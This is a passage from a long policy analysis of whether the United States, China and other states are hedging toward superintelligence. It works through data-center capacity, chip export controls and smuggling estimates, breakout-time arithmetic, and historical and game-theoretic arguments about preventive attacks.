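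The last test separates hedging from racing. A government that openly funds an all-out push for superintelligence has already decided to build it, so in Narang's terms it is sprinting. With AI, companies can also race toward superintelligence while their government has no policy on it, a situation that hardly arises with nuclear weapons.

Commercial growth also makes hedging cheap. A nuclear hedger may have to pay for an enrichment plant that its power industry doesn't need. In AI, companies already pay for the most expensive parts, so a government that wanted to hedge would only have to add what companies have no reason to provide, such as a plan to take over the data centers, a cleared team and a site that could survive an attack. The second and third tests are therefore more useful for identifying hedging than the size of a country's data centers.

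### Why companies build so much

Ordinary business motives can explain most of the world's AI data centers. The largest American technology companies are paying for their $670 billion of computing clusters in 2026 with their own profits and borrowing. They fear losing their highly profitable businesses in search, advertising, software and online retail to a competitor with better AI. They also face so much demand for AI that they can't get enough chips. A government reserve would look different, because some chips would be kept unused during a shortage.

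Even a large surplus would not show that a government was hedging. A company has to order chips before it knows how much demand there will be, a situation that economists call the newsvendor problem. Its most profitable choice is to build until:

P(demand ≤ capacity) = u / (u + o)

Here u is the profit the company loses for each chip it lacks, and o is its loss on each idle chip. If a missing chip costs three times as much as an idle one, the company should build enough to meet demand in 75 percent of the cases it considers possible, so it should expect to have idle chips three times out of four. If several competitors each plan to win the same customers, the industry's surplus will be even larger.

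In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber across the United States than anyone needed because they expected internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Several went bankrupt while most of the fiber sat unused.

AI companies could make the same mistake. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, JPMorganChase's report on the competition between the United States and China, treats monetization as an open question. If revenue disappointed investors, the United States could be left with millions of idle chips, which a government could take over with much less disruption than chips in use. A financial crash could make conversion easier without anyone having planned it.

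### The United States

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years. The money was private, but the setting made it easy to mistake Stargate for a government program. For example, a Chinese scholar writing in China-US Focus describes it as the cornerstone of an executive order on AI infrastructure, though President Biden had signed that order a week before the Stargate announcement.

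The Genesis Mission is a government program, but it is much smaller and has a different purpose. The White House launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts its launch at $5 billion, less than 1 percent of what the largest technology companies are spending on clusters this year. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists 12 projects that will share $159 million. Their teams will simulate a fusion machine, map underground heat and design enzymes, among other things. None of the teams is trying to build a more capable general AI system.

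The mission connects companies with national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons and employ thousands of people with security clearances. A government could build a protected AI team there. But the published projects involve universities and open science, and their funding, about $13 million each, would buy very little of the compute that a leading AI developer uses.

The phrase "Super Intelligence" in that announcement's title is little evidence of interest in superintelligence, because on September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella,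 2026) found that agencies were still using both terms. A foreign analyst who searched American documents for official interest in superintelligence would now find documents about geothermal wells and particle accelerators. For the United States, the test of official talk is now almost useless unless the speaker makes clear that the subject is AI far beyond human ability.

In a 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explicitly called for a program like the Manhattan Project to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating for supplies. Two of the commission's members discussed the report at CNAS's *Maintaining America's AI Edge* (2025). The commission was proposing a race to AGI, so its plan would not have counted as hedging even if Congress had adopted it. Critics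 objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

A later proposal, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), is closer to hedging. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how the government could run a national project and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They expect officials to realize suddenly that they need one, when it is too late to start on the protected buildings and trustworthy hardware, which take years to prepare. They therefore recommend starting some of this work even if the government never launches the project. A government that followed this advice would be buying the parts that commercial AI development doesn't supply.

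Their interviews also suggest that Washington was not hedging at the time. A former AI researcher said the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs." Officials who were deliberately keeping open the option of building superintelligence would presumably want to know how good the companies' models were and who could take charge of them.

The US government's legal power over private compute is broad but uncertain. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill its orders before those of other customers. It also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities, which is closer to what taking over data centers would require. The law firm Jones Walker describes the allocation power as largely untested since the Korean War.

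In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms for using its technology by the end of the week. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the act allowed this depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat. According to Lawfare, it chose instead to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and ban its products across the government.

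This shows that American officials are willing to threaten an AI company with compulsion. It is weaker evidence of a plan to commandeer compute, since the dispute was about how the military could use existing models. The act dates from 1950, so its existence is not evidence of what the government intends to do with AI.

The United States is the clearest case of a country that is not holding back. Its leading companies are openly trying to surpass human abilities, and the government encourages them to move fast. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how concern about AGI spread among Biden administration officials after the release of ChatGPT. A government that believes it is in a race has little reason to make its companies stop just short of superintelligence. The United States has more latent capacity than any other country, but the evidence so far points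 to a commercial race encouraged by the government rather than to hedging.

### China

China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program, formally the National Integrated Computing Network, would help the country shift its computing capacity quickly to building superintelligence. China's economic planning agency launched the network in 2022. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes eight planned hubs and ten clusters of data centers, which let a start-up in Shanghai train its model on chips in Inner Mongolia. Chinese officials could use the same connections to assign many sites to a single superintelligence project. The United States has no national system of this kind.

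China's public spending on AI is evidence against deliberate hedging. Its National AI Industry Investment Fund began with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, and provinces that want a share usually have to add their own money. Cities also compete to attract AI companies with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000. At $2 an hour per H100, $200,000 would rent about 11 of them for a year. A government preparing to build superintelligence quickly would want to concentrate its chips, but these subsidies divide them among many small users.

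Some of the vouchers do encourage independence from foreign suppliers. Beijing's city government reimburses 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent of the cost of foreign compute. Greater independence would help China keep adding compute during a dash to superintelligence if foreign suppliers cut it off, but it also protects ordinary companies from American export controls.

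China's idle computing capacity seems to come from overbuilding rather than deliberate hedging. Local governments and investors rushed to build AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 the Chinese press was reporting that many were nearly empty. Some were too far from their customers or had unsuitable chips. Officials responded with plans to sell the surplus through a national network, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to keep the chips in reserve.

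The Chinese government could probably take over private compute more easily than the American government could. A 2010 law allows it to requisition civilian property once it has declared a national defense mobilization. It also owns the three big telecommunications companies, which run many data centers, and could direct them without using that law. These powers, too, are general, and China would have them even if nobody there were interested in superintelligence.

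The closest thing China has to a state research team is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, came from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute works openly on general AI and has far less compute than the leading companies. There is no public evidence that China also has a secret team, though one could exist.

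China's official plans put economic use first. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a target of integrating AI into six areas, including science, industry and public administration, to a level of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. American Affairs notes that the plan mentions neither competition nor the United States. But the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, encourages researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence," alongside work on robots and AI agents.

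### The dispute over China's aims

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, makes one of the most detailed cases that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. The government's 2017 AI plan named general AI as a subject for mathematical research, and Xi Jinping called for breakthroughs at the frontier in 2018 and again in 2025. Local governments have adopted the goal explicitly. In 2023, for example, the city of Beijing published measures to pool compute from several clouds, pay for research on large models and explore new routes to AGI. Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy doesn't compete with this goal, because it provides revenue and political support for frontier research.

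Some of Johnson's evidence is ambiguous. The Chinese term he translates as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and the local competitions he cites in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were about innovative applications. He also counts a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the phrase he quotes from it refers to "general large models," which the Five-Year Plan lists separately from AGI.

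Kyle Chan reached the opposite conclusion in his congressional testimony, saying that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who was relieved in December 2025 that China didn't seem very "AGI-pilled," meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. But Ball worried that if China became convinced late, it might have to take greater risks to catch up.

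China may also be pursuing AGI in a way that requires fewer chips. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide push to develop AI through robots, vehicles and other machines that learn from the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the variety of Chinese efforts to government policy and constraints on the industry. If Chinese leaders expected AGI to come from robots, the country's largest data centers would be a poor guide to their intentions. A dash to superintelligence by converting those data centers would also be harder to explain, since most of their chips would be of little use without the data robots collect.

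Americans who suspect a national effort also cite Chinese spending. Harris and Harris write that China has announced infrastructure spending of about a quarter of a trillion dollars, which "could be viewed as a first decisive move" toward a coordinated superintelligence strategy. Their figure, which adjusts for China's lower prices, roughly matches the 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) in financing that the Bank of China promised the AI industry in January 2025. The adjustment makes sense for buildings and wages but not for imported chips, which cost China at least as much as anyone else. The bank planned to provide the money over five years, or about $27 billion a year, which is roughly 4 percent of what the largest American technology companies are spending in 2026.

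In the most recent detailed assessment, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes uses four interpretations, or "lenses," to examine whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He concludes that its approach is "a messy and still-developing mix of all the lenses." AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it doesn't guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will. According to American Affairs, the central government similarly has not settled on one path, though there are new reasons to believe that officials take superintelligence seriously.

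If Johnson is right, China is already pursuing the capability and has gone beyond hedging. Chan's view would mean that China has latent capacity but no policy of using it for superintelligence. Stokes's description comes closest to Narang's technical hedging, in which a state develops the technology and leaves the decision for later. But hedging has to be deliberate, and a government may leave a question open because it hasn't thought much about it.

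The test of restraint is inconclusive while China is short of chips, because a government that is holding back would behave much like one that can't go faster. Beijing's use of a large new supply would be better evidence. If it kept distributing compute among thousands of companies, that would strengthen the economic explanation. If it gave most of the new chips to one well-protected developer, that would suggest it was preparing for a dash or had begun one.

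### Smaller programs

Several other governments are paying for compute because they don't want to depend entirely on American or Chinese companies. The table gives the size of their best-known public plans and compares the total with the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. It counts each new European and South Korean chip as 2.5 H100s, which is about the speed of a chip in Nvidia's current systems.

| Place | Plan or facility | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
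|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | 1,250,000 | 85% |
| South Korea | About 260,000 Nvidia chips for government and companies | 650,000 | 44% |
| Britain | Twentyfold increase in public research compute by 2030 | 110,000 | 7% |
| India | About 38,000 chips for rent at subsidized prices | 38,000 | 3% |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, a public research supercomputer | 6,000 | 0.4% |

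The European, South Korean and British figures are for plans that governments or companies announced in 2025, so much of this hardware may not arrive for years. The table also leaves out most private data centers. But all countries other than the United States and China together had only about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. American Affairs describes those two as the only countries that can realistically compete at the frontier.

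The earlier formula gives a rough idea of whether such a program could support a dash. The example project needed 24 months of work from 10 percent of a country's compute. If that country is the United States with 30 million H100 equivalents, the project needs 72 million H100-months of effective work. Suppose South Korea gave it all 650,000 H100 equivalents, received no more chips, and tripled its software efficiency each year, a monthly growth rate of 0.092. The project would take:

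T = ln(1 + 0.092 × 72 / 0.65) / 0.092 ≈ 26 months

An American developer with 10 percent of its country's compute would finish in 9.6 months, without any government dash. South Korea would therefore finish well over a year after an ordinary American company. That would make a dash a poor option for South Korea if most of the advantage goes to whoever is first.

If superintelligence needed only one-tenth as much compute, South Korea would need less than eight months to build it, though the American developer would need only two. On present evidence, none of these programs gives its owner a dependable way to build superintelligence quickly, but the larger ones could become latent capacity if methods improved faster than expected.

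Their governments don't seem to be seeking that option anyway. They mostly talk about jobs, public services, national languages and control over their own data. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to a protected research team. It employs government specialists who study the most capable models, but its job is to test them, not build them. Japan, the standard example of a nuclear hedger, has concentrated much of its public support on chipmaking. It is backing Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido, which could give Japan a domestic supply that most countries lack.

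The motive resembles insurance hedging in one respect. European and Asian officials worry that the United States might restrict their access to chips or cloud services, much as some allies worry that it might withdraw its nuclear protection. But these officials want to insure against losing ordinary AI services, and a modest amount of domestic compute can partly do that without being enough to build superintelligence.

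South Korea may be more able to influence other countries' attempts to build superintelligence quickly than to make its own, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that new AI chips need.

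## Export controls and China's longer breakout time

Countries that supply chips, chipmaking machines or memory can lengthen another country's breakout time by restricting exports, without needing access to its data centers. The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking machines, aiming to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

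### Fewer chips to convert, slower expansion

Controls on finished chips reduce the number that Beijing could convert on the first day of a dash. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many more chips Chinese factories can make afterwards. The table gives estimates of both effects, using the earlier formula for breakout time. It uses the same example project, which needs 72 million H100-months of effective work, and assumes the government takes half of the country's compute and software efficiency triples each year.

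| H100 equivalents in the country at the start | Dash if no new chips arrive | Dash if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| China without smuggled chips: 1.3 million | 26 months | 18 months |
| China at the end of 2025: 2 million | 22 months | 15 months |
| China with 600,000 more: 2.6 million | 20 months | 14 months |
| China with a quarter of the world's compute: 10 million | 9 months | 7 months |
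| United States at the end of 2026: 30 million | 4 months | 3.5 months |

In this example, smuggled chips shorten a Chinese dash by two to four months, while cutting off all new chips lengthens it by six to eight. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory could therefore matter more than closing the remaining smuggling routes, but only if they stopped China's compute from growing, and they have not done so.

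The row with 10 million is a guess at what China might have without export controls. Chinese companies might not have bought that many chips anyway, because they have less money than American companies. Chan compares the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

The controls also delay China less if superintelligence needs less compute. With a tenth of the compute requirement and no new chips, China would need five to six months and the United States about two weeks. The American lead would shrink from a year and a half to about five months.

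### American rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the controls. It rates a chip by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| Sending China an H200 or a weaker chip | Officials decide case by case |
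| Sending China a Blackwell or newer chip | Officials normally refuse |
| Sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's site in a third country | Officials normally refuse |
| Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | The seller needs a license, unless a qualifying American company is the final user |
| Supplying chips to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | The seller needs a license |
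| Making advanced chips for a designer without approval | Officials presume that the chips are for AI data centers |
| Selling China HBM or advanced chipmaking machines | The seller needs a license |

The main relaxation came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for chips below 21,000 TPP, about 1.3 times the H100's score. The seller has to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. For any given chip, it can ship China at most half as many as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

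In November the government tightened the rules again by adding license requirements for the five countries and for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The 12 million TPP threshold equals only about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

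It also strengthened checks on chip factories. McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that these checks should prevent Chinese shell companies from getting AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. He expects Congress to pass three more measures by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling China any immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind it can still buy. The Chip Security Act is meant to help exporters check where their chips end up. The three acts are not yet law, but on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

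China is preparing export controls too. In October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to news reports, the draft would restrict companies' deployment of certain models overseas, but would exempt technology that is already public and access through websites. These controls would do little to lengthen an American dash, since American developers don't depend on Chinese chips, but they could make it harder for foreigners to obtain Chinese methods, including any that reduce the need for compute.

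### The H200s in Hong Kong

Nvidia made its first legal shipments of H200s to China in August 2026, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending October 25. In November it said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

The Chinese government had already withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Several major internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

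An H200 does as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal almost a third of the compute China had at the end of 2025. Because they are already on Chinese territory, the government could let them into the mainland quickly. A government preparing an immediate dash would presumably have done so already. Beijing's refusal suggests that it currently cares more about building an independent chip industry than about adding compute as fast as possible.

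### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central estimate of 660,000 is higher because much smuggling escapes detection. Grunewald concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

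*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted chips enter China. Universities acquire some, and intermediaries send others through Southeast Asia. The paper also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, spent the same sum on Nvidia servers. McGuire writes that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean entity took ownership of it. About three weeks before the certification, the US government had blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Megaspeed had no customers yet and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, with Alibaba as its main customer. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do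 not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. American investigators are trying to determine whether it sent chips into China.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." For years before, he had said there was no evidence of smuggling. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

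The hearing did not establish how many chips had reached China. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire found the answers evasive. In a private House interview two days earlier, Huang had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to a count by the committees that PBS News reported in *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

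Estimates of China's breakout time depend on how many chips have been smuggled into the country, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If no new chips arrived, a dash in the example would take 24 months with the low figure and 19 months with the high one. Even if American officials knew everything else, their estimates would therefore span five months.

The controls also don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned buyers in California. Chips that stay there would help little in a Chinese dash, because American officials could seize them. But McGuire suspects that one such buyer, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, may have kept supplying Megaspeed.

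### How far the controls have slowed China

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind the American frontier, and that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get. But the lag can't be attributed to the controls alone, because Chinese developers also have less capital. Software may also contribute. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

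A lag of several months is surprisingly short for a country with less than a fifth of America's compute. Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. They use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, and store numbers in fewer bits. DeepSeek has reduced the calculations needed to relate distant parts of a long text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to collect their models' answers and train on them, a technique called distillation.

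These methods could offset much of the shortage, at least for a while. China's dash with 2 million H100 equivalents and no new chips would take about 12 months instead of 22 if Chinese software efficiency improved 16-fold a year, the low end of the earlier estimate for developers who are catching up. But that pace could last only until Chinese developers caught up. American companies can also adopt the efficiency methods that Chinese researchers publish and apply them to far more chips.

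China could also weaken the controls by building its own chipmaking equipment. Chan reports that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, has begun testing a Chinese-built immersion lithography machine. If the machine works reliably, the MATCH Act's ban on ASML's machines would delay Chinese expansion but not prevent it.

So far, export controls appear to have limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. That limit would still matter in a dash to superintelligence that relied on automated researchers.

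### Reasons to act early

A state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight now, while it is still relatively strong. Its rival can promise not to exploit a future advantage, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A leading state has the same reason to act early if it expects its lead to fade.

Export controls could put Beijing in this position if superintelligence is close, because China's share of the world's compute would be smallest when compute mattered most. Starting a dash immediately would not help much. In the example, China would need at least 15 months, while an ordinary American developer with a tenth of US compute would finish in less than 10 months. Beijing would have more reason to steal an American model or sabotage the leading project.

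If superintelligence is a decade away, the incentive could reverse. Chan thinks the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the long run, in which case Beijing can wait and Washington has to worry about a fading lead. Some American officials might then want to use the advantage while they have it, either by racing ahead or by disabling Chinese data centers.

But the controls also make an American preventive attack less urgent, because they lengthen China's breakout time. If a Chinese dash to superintelligence took 22 months, an American government that reviewed its intelligence every month would have well over a year to confirm a warning and negotiate. It would have far less time if China owned 10 million H100 equivalents.

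Export controls also reduce what China would lose if chip production in Taiwan stopped. Chinese companies can't freely buy TSMC's most advanced chips, which American companies depend on. A Chinese leader who expected to lose the race to superintelligence might therefore see a blockade or invasion of Taiwan as a way to stop the growth of American computing capacity.

Invading Taiwan would be a slow way for China to catch up. The United States would keep the chips it already had. Even if it received no more, and China's compute somehow kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would need about three years to go from 2 million H100 equivalents to 30 million. China would probably also lose much of its own supply, since TSMC makes the H200 and Epoch AI considers China more exposed to such a disruption than the United States. An invasion might help China in a long race, but fear of imminent American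 superintelligence would not be a good reason to invade.

### The American debate of 1963 and 1964

American leaders seriously considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, in the journal International Security. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

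In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear plants. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and doubted that the United States could find all the important sites. On September 15 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, though they would consider destroying the plants if war with China began for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

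The test showed that the planner was right about the sites. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium and thought its uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, but the bomb contained enriched uranium. An attack focused on the suspected plutonium reactor could have left the source of the bomb's uranium intact. A modern attacker might make a similar mistake by bombing the largest data centers while the decisive work continued elsewhere.

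The comparison is weaker in two respects. The officials of 1964 concluded that they could live with a Chinese bomb because the United States would still have far more bombs. A government that expected superintelligence to give its first owner lasting supremacy might not reach the same conclusion. On the other hand, China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons then, and it now has hundreds of them.

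### Stokes's proposed exercise

Stokes's CNAS report recommends that the United States conduct an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described this recommendation more dramatically, as a call to prepare for options "up to and including military strikes" on data centers.

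Stokes's recommendation does not mention strikes. The passages that Wilkins quotes come from a discussion of what a state that had fallen behind could do, such as infiltrating a rival's facilities or launching cyberattacks. Such an exercise could examine bombing as one option, but it could also lead officials to decide never to attack, as the 1964 studies did. Stokes's other recommendations include talks with China about AGI, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

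An exercise could still alarm Beijing, which might take it for planning and move its data centers underground. But American officials who had never thought about intervention would probably make worse decisions if they had only weeks to respond to an ambiguous warning.

### Racing despite a shared danger

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) models two players who can each wait or deploy AGI. "Preemption" here means deploying before the rival does, not attacking the rival. Deployment by either player may cause a catastrophe that ruins both.

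A simplified version shows the main result. Let V be the value of winning, S what the loser receives, I the cost of deployment, D the damage from a catastrophe and p its probability. The player who deploys first can expect:

First = (1 − p)V − pD − I

The player who comes second can expect:

Second = (1 − p)S − pD

The payoff from going first exceeds the payoff from coming second by (1 − p)(V − S) − I. The catastrophe, D, cancels out because both players suffer it either way. If V is 100, S is 0, I is 10, D is 200 and p is 40 percent, going first is worth −30 and coming second is worth −80. Each player therefore deploys to avoid coming second, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls such conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

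The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything, that the race is already under way, and that each player expects the other to deploy. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race. Mutual restraint can be stable in that model if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

The assumption that the loser gets nothing may be the most doubtful. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If the loser in the example received 90 instead of 0, the difference would be 0.6 × 10 − 10 = −4, and neither player would gain by rushing. Tan suggests creating this situation through agreements to share the prize, or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. It is hard to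 see who could enforce such liability against the United States or China.

Export controls that keep China more than a year behind also prevent it from preempting in Tan's sense, because it can't deploy first, and they give the leader less reason to cut corners on safety. But China may then consider sabotage, which the model leaves out.

### Why an early attack may not follow

Supporters of controls can argue that the delay gives governments time to negotiate. Trump and Xi took a step toward negotiation in May 2026, when they met in Beijing, discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The argument is weaker if the controls damage those talks. In July, when Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defense bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply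 chains*).

Nuclear weapons give both sides a much stronger reason for restraint. A government that weighs an attack purely by its consequences would attack only if:

q · r · L > n · N + C

Here q is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain the feared capability, r is the chance that the attack prevents it, and L is the resulting loss. n is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, N is the cost of that war, and C covers all other costs. In the earlier example, a warning had a 29 percent chance of being real. If q is 29 percent, r is 50 percent, and losing the race would be as bad as nuclear war, the attack makes sense only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 15 percent, even ignoring C. A missile strike on Chinese or American soil could easily carry a higher risk than that. Covert sabotage might carry a lower one, and Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale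 retaliation, so nuclear deterrence does less to prevent sabotage than to prevent bombing.

The idea that China might attack because it is falling behind in AI is inferred from what a government in its position could want. No known Chinese document or official statement shows that Beijing is planning such an attack. Beijing has publicly responded to the controls by protesting, subsidizing its own chip industry and drafting export rules. A government that thought it was running out of time would also be unlikely to leave 600,000 advanced chips in Hong Kong.

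## Compute built in the Gulf and allied states

American companies are also building AI data centers abroad, partly because large power connections take so long to get at home. These sites are harder to count as one country's breakout capacity, because control over a site includes owning the chips, operating them, making the laws that apply, supplying the electricity, and being able to seize the site by force. Americans have all five kinds of control over a data center in Tennessee, while the United States and the host country share them at a site in the Gulf.

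### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest such project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). The two countries' presidents unveiled it in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 will build the campus and American companies will help run it. Its compute is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president, controls G42.

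The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. As of November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no running capacity there. It projected the first 200 megawatts, or about 253,000 H100 equivalents, in December, and the full gigawatt, or about 2 million, in early 2028. The December date is uncertain because the latest satellite image Epoch AI used was a year old and showed two partly built halls. In late October, G42 still had not said when in 2026 the cluster would start, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

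### The Saudi projects

Saudi Arabia is building data centres through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain aims for 1.9 GW by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034, but the projects under way are much smaller. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and a partner have begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea. In October Humain invited bids to build another 100 MW site in Riyadh.

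Much of the Saudi capacity is for foreign customers. Of the 84 MW that Humain added to its plans with Nvidia in October, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius will be the first customer at Humain's campus in Neom, the Red Sea development zone that includes Oxagon.

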